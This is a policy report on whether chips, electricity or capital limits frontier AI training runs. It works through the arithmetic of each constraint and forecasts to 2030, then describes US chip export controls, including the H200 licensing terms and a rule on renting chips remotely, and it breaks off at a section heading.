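# Designing AI governance that works whether chips, power or capital limits training

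## What chips, power and capital do, and when one of them binds

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a vast body of text and other data well. Each step is simple arithmetic, but *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ calculations. If everybody on Earth did one calculation a second, this would take about 400 million years.

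Companies train a frontier model in months because they can get many thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and the money for both. Governments that want a say over frontier AI have taken an interest in these inputs because training depends on them. Customs officers can stop a chip at a border, a utility can refuse a grid connection, and a ministry can screen an investment. Whether any of these measures makes a training run smaller depends on which input was scarcest to begin with.

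Training data, skilled labour and latency (the delay in passing results from chip to chip) can also limit a training run. The research group Epoch AI examined data and latency alongside power and chips in a 2024 forecast. This report focuses on chips, power and capital.

### What each input contributes

Chips do the arithmetic in training. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are processors that do very many multiplications and additions at once. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers compare chips by their FLOP per second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers.

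Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them means little, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are theoretical speeds, and real performance can differ.

Power runs the chips and everything around them, so a developer who has bought chips but has no electricity for them cannot use them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its server contains other processors and connections, and the building needs cooling. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, multiplies the 700 watts by 1.82 for the server and by 1.08 for the building, which comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Other estimates are higher. The 2024 forecast used 1.7 kilowatts, and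 for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a facility at peak draws 2.44 times as much as its chips alone.

Capital pays for all of this before the model brings in any revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and the rest for buildings, electrical equipment, labour and land. The total is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt when measured against the power of the whole facility, including cooling.

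Few developers have that much cash, but they can get others to finance them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the sale, agreed to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. A developer's budget therefore depends on how much others will advance against its future payments, and it can be several times the developer's income.

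### Training compute is a product

The total number of operations that go into training a model is its training compute, which analysts state in FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe how regulators in the United States and the European Union came to use it for picking out models that may pose large-scale risks. When a developer does not publish the figure, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware:

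*training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration*

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, so large runs typically reach 30 to 50%.

Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the formula. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed, those chips would have done about 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates the actual total at 4 × 10²⁵, which implies a utilisation of about 40%. The cluster needed about 27 megawatts.

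Power and capital act through the formula's first term, the number of chips, because they determine how many a developer can switch on. Epoch AI found that, for leading models since 2018, the number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold, while utilisation trended only slightly upward. On those figures, the number of chips explains roughly 40% of the growth in training compute. The other terms matter for rules because a developer who cannot get more chips may still be able to run its existing ones for longer.

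### The limiting rule

Every chip in a run needs to exist, to have electricity and to have somebody pay for it. The number a developer can use is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

*usable chips = the smallest of (chips obtainable), (power ÷ power per chip), (budget ÷ all-in cost per chip)*

The input that gives the smallest number is the binding input. The others are slack, meaning that the developer has, or could get, more of them than it can use. Ecologists call this idea Liebig's law of the minimum. A teaching calculator from Stanford University applies it to AI computing, limiting overall growth to the rate of the slowest-growing input among chips, memory, energy and networking.

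Suppose a developer can find a million chips for sale, has a gigawatt of power and can raise $20 billion. Suppose also that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts and costs $40,000, including its share of the servers, network and building.

| Input | Available | Needed per chip | Chips it allows | Cut it can absorb before the run shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Power | 1 GW | 1.4 kW | about 714,000 | 30% |
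| Capital | $20 billion | $40,000 | 500,000 | none |

If capital binds, the developer trains on 500,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, a 100-day run uses about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 43 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. This scale is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, though that had to cover both training and serving customers.

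Suppose a government cuts the supply of chips by 20%. The developer can find 800,000 instead of a million, but it still buys 500,000 and trains the same model. The run shrinks only if supply falls by more than half. A 10% cut in the budget, by contrast, immediately removes 50,000 chips. If the budget instead doubles to $40 billion, the run grows by only 43%, because the developer runs out of power at 714,000 chips.

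The arithmetic leaves some things out, and a few of them could change a regulator's mind.

The most awkward complication is that prices can change. The example holds the cost of a chip fixed while supply falls, but other buyers competing for the same chips could push it up. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expect that any limit on the output of AI chips would raise the price of computing. If the 20% cut raised the all-in cost per chip from $40,000 to $44,000, the $20 billion would buy about 455,000 chips and the run would shrink by 9%. So limiting an input that isn't the binding constraint can still shrink a run by raising that input's price. The size of the effect depends on the market, which the regulator controls much less than the limit itself.

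The example also puts every chip into one run of fixed length, but real developers can vary both. Doubling the run to 200 days doubles the training compute with no extra chips, although Epoch AI judged in a 2024 forecast that runs of more than a year were unlikely, since developers want to move on to better methods. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at the three developers with available figures, including OpenAI. A developer short of chips could therefore protect its largest run by dropping some experiments.

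A developer that rents a data centre needs to find only the yearly payment, provided that somebody else has raised the capital to build it. A one-gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions of dollars to build, but Epoch AI puts the annual cost of owning and running one at about $8.5 billion, including construction costs spread over its useful life.

Finally, the rule identifies the tightest constraint for one developer at a time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a company's tightest constraint depends on its existing contracts and assets. One firm may be waiting for a grid connection to run its chips while a rival has a powered building and no chips to put in it.

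### Three ways to use a lever

A lever here means a legal power over one of the inputs to training. Sastry and colleagues sort what governments can do with computing power into visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (changing who gets computing power, and how much) and enforcement (making rules stick). A regulator unsure which input limits training may find it useful to distinguish limits on quantity, conditions on access and duties to report, because they depend on scarcity to very different degrees.

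A quantity limit caps how much of an input developers can have. Sastry and colleagues discuss one version, a "compute quota", which is a legal ceiling on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. Price effects aside, a quantity limit has no effect unless it holds developers below what the binding input already allows. To hold the developer in the example to 400,000 chips, a government could cap its chips at 400,000, its power at 560 megawatts or its spending at $16 billion. A chip cap of 600,000 or a power cap of 800 megawatts would be too loose to affect the run. Sastry and colleagues note that a compute quota doesn't let the government choose who gets the chips, beyond pricing some buyers out.

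A condition on access lets developers have the input only if they meet certain terms. Under American export policy, exporters who want a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China must show that the sale will not reduce the supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. A government could also require a safety test or an inspection. The developer in the example has twice as many chips on offer as it can afford, but it still needs 500,000 of them and gets none if it refuses the terms. The condition therefore affects the developer even though chips are slack.

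A condition on access can still work when there are more chips for sale than a developer needs, but it has to cover more of the supply. If a developer needs 500,000 chips and a million are for sale, a condition on half of them achieves little, because the developer can buy all it needs from the other half. If only 500,000 were for sale, a condition on half of them would leave a developer that refused it with 250,000 chips, enough for a run half the size.

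A reporting duty requires someone to tell the government what they have or are doing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in 2025, required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, verify their customers' identities and report heavy use.

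Such a reporting duty works whichever input binds, since a training run uses all three. The run in the example uses 500,000 chips, 700 megawatts and $20 billion, and a regulator who sees two of those figures can check the third. If a developer declares 200,000 chips of this type but draws 700 megawatts, it needs to explain why it uses so much power for that many chips. However, reporting alone doesn't restrain developers. It also puts commercial and strategic secrets in one office, which Sastry and colleagues expect would make that office a prime target for spies.

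### Slow rules and fast shortages

Shortages have moved from one input to another too quickly for a government to identify the binding one and write a quantity limit for it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one chip, as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the tightest constraint was perhaps high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. In May 2026, CNAS found that company leaders were pointing to the factories that make the chips as the bottleneck.

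All of those are stages in the supply of chips, so they do not show the limit moving from chips to power or capital, though such a change is easy to imagine. The 2024 forecast was that power would bind first in the years to 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says chips or power are unlikely to stop training runs from growing at current rates before 2030 "if investment is sustained", so its forecast depends on capital.

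New supply is slow to build. A chip factory takes three to five years, and the data centres that Epoch AI tracks have taken, or are expected to take, between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. The balance between chips, power and capital can still shift within months, because these projects add capacity in large blocks and lenders can change their minds faster than companies can build.

Legislation can take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Agencies with existing powers can act sooner. The United States extended its chip controls to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. But anyone drafting a quantity limit that will take years to pass has to guess what will be scarce when it takes effect.

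The bet can go wrong in either direction. Suppose the government in the example caps the developer at 800,000 chips while capital binds. At first the cap only adds some paperwork. Then investors become more willing to fund the developer, its budget doubles, and it secures 1.4 gigawatts of power. It could now run a million chips, but the cap keeps it from using a fifth of them, even though nobody has changed the rule or decided that it should start limiting the developer now.

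## Estimating which input will limit training, and how sure to be

Nobody publishes a regularly updated measure of which input limits the largest training runs, so a regulator has to infer the limiting input from what AI companies complain about, how much of each component they buy and how fast their spending grows.

### What has run short since 2024

Epoch AI identified advanced packaging as the main bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025 by estimating how much of each component went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips. The four were then taking nearly all the output of CoWoS, the packaging process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so one could get more only if another got less. TSMC later expanded, and their share settled at 80 to 85%.

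The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened next. The four designers' share of world supply jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and by the second half of the year they were buying nearly all of it. Scarcity explains only part of the jump, because new American export controls had shut out Chinese customers, who received about seven million stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone. Stronger evidence of scarcity is that all three makers had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

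Logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut processors, were easier to get. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. By May 2026, when CNAS published *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, they had little room left to do so on the most important production lines. TSMC ran its 3-nanometre lines, which make Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's TPUv7, at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. From late 2025 it ran them near or above 100%, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers had already booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028 and all the output of a planned Arizona factory that it hadn't started building.

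Another factory would take two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Manufacturers could have started sooner, but TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as demand for AI chips grew rapidly. CNAS traces their caution to the pandemic, when customers double-booked orders and left manufacturers with factories they didn't need. Memory makers had overbuilt before, and successive gluts have reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

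Power is harder to place in this sequence. CNAS calls it the most common constraint on AI scaling in 2024 and 2025, the same two years in which packaging and then memory ran short. Both accounts can be right, because component shortages limited how many chips the world made, while a lack of power limited how many a particular company could switch on. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. By early 2026, OpenAI's executives said their constraint had moved from power to chips, and in March the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said it was memory.

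Some of these statements are weak evidence by themselves. Wei said in January 2026 that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers and not electricity, but a chip manufacturer gains when investors believe it can sell everything it makes. His remark is more credible because TSMC's customers describe the same shortage and the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2023, has gone up.

A bigger difficulty is that nearly all of this evidence concerns how fast companies can add computing power for every purpose, including experiments and serving customers, while a regulator of training needs to know what limits the largest run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasts. A developer short of chips can therefore still enlarge its biggest run by taking chips from other work, though this makes the run more expensive.

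### Forecasts to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI tried to compare the constraints directly by estimating how large a training run each would allow in 2030. For chips and power, it projected the total supply, estimated how much one developer could put into a single run, and converted the result into FLOP. It assumed a run would last between two and nine months.

| Constraint | What one run could draw on in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
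|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a quantity in supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit training first, followed by chip manufacturing.

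The ranges are wide because each depends on several guesses. For power across many sites, the researchers started from about 40 GW of American data centre capacity and assumed it would grow by 15% a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. They set aside 60 GW for ordinary computing, which left 30 GW for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to about 8 GW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW, so the central estimate leaves only about 2 GW to spare, and modest changes to the growth rates and starting points widen that estimate to a range of 2 to 45 GW.

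The ranges for chips and for power across many sites overlap from 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, so a regulator should treat any claim about which would limit training first as a best guess. The table has no row for capital because the study covered technical feasibility, without settling whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Power has since arrived faster than the study assumed. It expected AI in the United States to have about 30 GW by 2030, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If half of that was American, the country already had half the capacity expected for 2030, with more than four years to go. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not count the same equipment, but the gap is large enough to suggest that utilities' plans were a poor guide to how much power AI companies would connect.

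A year after the first study, Epoch AI worked with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, on a forecast of how much power the largest runs would demand. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) starts from the growth of training compute, at four- to fivefold a year, and allows for two things that reduce the power needed. Leading chips do about 40% more arithmetic per unit of energy each year, and runs will probably get 10 to 20% longer, which spreads the work over more days. Taking the middle of these ranges gives:

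*growth in power = 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8-fold a year*

The power used by frontier runs had actually grown 2.2-fold a year. Allowing for both, Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, up from a little over 100 MW in 2025. This forecast covers demand and does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. It can help a regulator plan for how much power a developer will want if nothing else gets in the way, but it leaves open whether power will limit training.

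### The dispute over American power

The firmest statement that power is already the limiting input is *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, Maryam Cope's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For decades, until the mid-2000s, engineers could shrink the parts of a chip and lower their voltage together, so computers got faster without running much hotter. Cope argues that AI capability now grows with the available power multiplied by how efficiently the whole system uses it, and that power supply limits how quickly new computing capacity can start operating. Developers wait for grid connections and permits, and transformers and switchgear are scarce.

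Cope's formula is right, but it cannot show which input limits training. Training compute equals power multiplied by operations per unit of energy and by time, and it also equals chips multiplied by their speed and by time. Both equations hold whichever input is scarce. To show that power is the limit, Cope would need evidence that chips without electricity are more common than powered buildings without chips, and the paper doesn't offer any. Its most striking source is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. ASML told investors in 2024 that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability", but only if the industry failed to deal with cost and power.

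Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI disagreed in December 2025, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than people think. The relative costs support them. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so a gigawatt of hardware that lasts five years loses about $6 billion in value each year it sits idle. A developer whose hardware would otherwise sit idle can afford to pay far more than the usual price for electricity. In 2024, Epoch AI had estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the run's chips by 2030, and that companies could add gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to.

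Developers are already buying equipment to generate their own power instead of relying on the grid. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data centre research firm, counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power generation, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter of 2026, but warns of substantial risk between an order and a finished project. So far, power supply at the largest sites has roughly kept up. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. This is near the bottom of the 2.2- to 2.9-fold growth that the forecast with EPRI requires. Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses, which makes it less important to find all the power in one place.

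Much of the disagreement comes from how far ahead people look. A developer that lacks an electrical transformer can't solve the problem with money this year, but it can have its own power station in four years. On this evidence, power will often delay a particular company or site, but it is less likely to limit the largest training runs for years unless governments stop companies from building their own supply.

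### Why capital may bind next

The largest developers can still raise money, but the growth in spending is hard to sustain. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Much of this spending comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres.

Analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex) to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If the analysts are right, capital will stop growing about when chip factories begun in 2026 start to open. But the consensus has a poor record. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts'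 estimate of AI capex for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

The hyperscalers are also running out of their own cash to spend. Epoch AI found that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. If those rates continued, combined capex would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's already did, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. Companies can cover the gap by borrowing or selling shares, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon has sold bonds. But the pace of spending then depends on outside investors.

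For now these investors are willing. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's building programme that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the loan for chips, where Broadcom covers most losses, but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion with no such cover and a lower-priority claim on repayment. Much of the money was committed before Anthropic's revenue took off, so the deal is fair evidence of lenders' optimism, but much weaker evidence of what they would do after an AI company had missed a payment. Capital may already be limiting smaller firms. The Information described it as the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out AI chips.

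The longer-term case for capital rests on how much of the world's computing power the leading developers already use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers had less than half. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. OpenAI could grow faster than the total because there were plenty of chips that others would otherwise have used. If OpenAI and Anthropic start from 20% and these growth rates continue, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that they can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

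If the world's stock of AI computing power is to grow fourfold a year, the yearly additions to it must also quadruple. AI chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1-fold, a year. In 2025, new capacity grew 2.7-fold while hyperscalers spent 70% more, which suggests that a dollar bought about 60% more computing. At that rate, spending would still have to grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means $2.5 trillion in 2028 and more than $6 trillion in 2029, or over 5% of the world's current output. Epoch AI says only that capital spending would have to more than double each year, and thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

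Capital could limit training well before anyone refuses to lend. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that investors would rather fund growth in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see the returns from each step before funding the next. As projects take longer to complete, each funding decision comes later and growth slows.

Such a slowdown would affect training runs late, because they can take a larger share of existing capacity. Epoch AI projects that training compute will grow four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. If runs don't get longer, one run's share of the world's capacity roughly doubles each year, going from 2.5% to 10% in about two years. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. A developer with that share would soon need nearly all of it for a single run, leaving little for customers or experiments.

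As of autumn 2026, the leading developers' spending on computing is still growing faster than the supply of AI chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI reported in October. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings.

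In November 2026, Epoch AI wrote that demand for chips still exceeded supply. Some buyers were nonetheless getting many more chips, since the total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped had doubled in a single quarter. Suppliers disagree about how long the shortage will last. Wei said in April that TSMC's supply would not meet demand until 2027, whereas the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could continue until 2030.

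### How one shortage leads to another

Companies order inputs years ahead, and they order less of one if they expect to run short of another. According to CNAS, a company that expects to lack power doesn't buy chips it cannot run, which gives chip manufacturers less reason to expand.

Suppose a developer wants 700,000 chips in 2029 but expects to have power for only 500,000. It orders 500,000, and TSMC and the memory makers, already wary of overbuilding, plan for that number. In 2028 the developer finds a site with its own gas turbines and could run all 700,000, but by then it is too late to build the factory that would have made the other 200,000. Chips now limit training because the developer and its suppliers planned for a power shortage.

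Something like this may have happened between 2024 and 2026, when complaints shifted from power to chips. CNAS does not estimate the size of the effect, and it puts more weight on the manufacturers' memories of past gluts. The same mechanism could work in reverse. A developer that can't get chips has less reason to pay for a grid connection, so power may be short again when the new chip factories open. Governments can also cause such a shift. CNAS warns that restricting chip exports to allies could make powered data centres the binding constraint again, because American companies build many of their data centres abroad.

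Capital can cause a shortage, and it can also relieve one after a delay. Customers who offer to pay for SK Hynix's production lines would be funding memory that arrives years later. If investors lose confidence in the meantime, the memory may arrive when nobody can afford to use it.

A rule can therefore affect an input it doesn't mention. If a government announces in 2027 that it will cap how much power AI data centres can use from 2029, developers may cut their chip orders at once. Chip manufacturers may then decide not to build some factories, and those factories would still be missing if the government later lifted the cap.

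### Rough odds for a designer

Epoch AI, EPRI and CNAS give ranges and judgements, but none of them estimates how likely each input is to limit training. Anyone writing a rule needs at least rough probabilities. The odds below are a judgement based on the evidence above. They cover the largest training runs by American developers and assume that chips, power or capital sets the limit.

| Period | Chips | Power | Capital |
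|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 2028–2029 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 2030–2031 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Chips are the most likely limit in 2027 because few of the factories that manufacturers started building after the shortage appeared can open by then. Their probability is no higher than 60% because a developer can still move chips from other work to its largest training run. The probability that power will be the limit stays at 25% throughout. Demand for power will keep rising steeply, but developers have found ways to avoid relying on the grid and can afford to use them. Capital becomes a more likely limit as the leading developers use up the computing power they can take from others, and as the cost of continued growth approaches several percent of world output.

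Any of these numbers could be wrong by 20 percentage points. Analysts raised their estimate of 2026 capex by half in six months, even though they were forecasting the year they were already in. In August 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first input to limit training by 2030. That may still prove right, but within 18 months company leaders were talking about chips. A single event can also affect several inputs at once. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing power, but could slow the building of data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

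A designer can use the table to test a proposal. If a legislature starts drafting a cap on chips now and brings it into force in 2029, there is about a 40% chance that chips will be the input limiting training at that point. With an error of 20 points either way, the chance could be from 20% to 60%. If the cap would be worth having at 60% but not at 20%, the case for it depends on a forecast that nobody can make with confidence.

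## Controlling chips: what the lever can do

Governments have regulated chips more than power or capital because so few companies can make them. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. SK Hynix and Micron hold close to 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Samsung has most of the rest. TSMC also packages nearly all leading American AI chips on its CoWoS lines.

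Most of these companies are outside the United States, but American export rules still apply to them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or tools, and advanced chip factories depend on both. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules.

These are export rules, aimed mainly at China. They don't limit how many chips an American developer may buy for a data centre in the United States. A government could work through the same few companies to limit domestic training, but it would need a different legal power.

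### Equipment, memory and manufacturing

The earliest point of control is the machinery that makes chips. A company needs a licence to ship controlled chipmaking tools to China, and the decision depends on the tool's specifications and what the receiving factory makes. For logic chips, American rules count 16/14 nanometres and below as advanced. These figures name manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American authority over equipment made abroad, and allied governments have their own controls.

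Chip controls have held back Chinese factories. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, is stuck at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025.

In December 2024, the United States also began requiring a licence to export HBM to China if it moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The control covers memory sold by itself, so a Chinese buyer with access to licensed Nvidia H200s can get the HBM3e inside them, which it could not buy separately.

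Chip manufacturers and packaging companies have duties too. TSMC made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, that went illicitly to Huawei in 2023 and 2024. BIS responded in January 2025 with a due-diligence rule. A manufacturer must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data centre chip if the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status, unless there is evidence to the contrary. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

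### Finished chips and the H200

For finished chips, BIS measures total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number*

An H200 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same with 16-bit numbers, because it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Since 2023, the main TPP limit for data centre chips going to China has been 4,800, just below the A100's TPP. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their silicon area.

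A chip above the limit can be exported only with a licence, and BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for China. In January 2026 it replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, does not.

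The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States. Shipments of a product to China, measured in TPP, also can't exceed half of what the company has shipped for American use. On the way, qualifying chips pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff.

IFP estimated how many H200s the half-volume cap would allow. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. If about 2.1 million of them were H200s and 75% of those went to American sites, the cap would allow half of the American total, or about 790,000. Allowing for incomplete sales data and AMD's chips, IFP put the cap at 817,000 to one million.

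Actual sales have been far below the ceiling. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that exports so far had been "minimal". The first Beijing-approved deliveries came in August. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, a family that includes the H200, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the ceiling.

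The main reason is that Beijing has restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Congress may tighten American chip export controls. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the three chip bills were not yet law as of 4 December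 2026.

### Rented chips

A developer can train a model on chips it never owns or imports. Until November 2026, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop customers from getting around chip controls this way.

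The rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This requirement also covers a data centre owner who changes what the chips are for. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

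Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a fifteenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The limit therefore covers rentals of clusters much smaller than those needed for today's largest training runs.

The same rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but most of the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The narrower replacement restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and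 Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of chips being passed on. Qualifying American companies can still send chips to their own operations in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment.

### Checking where chips are

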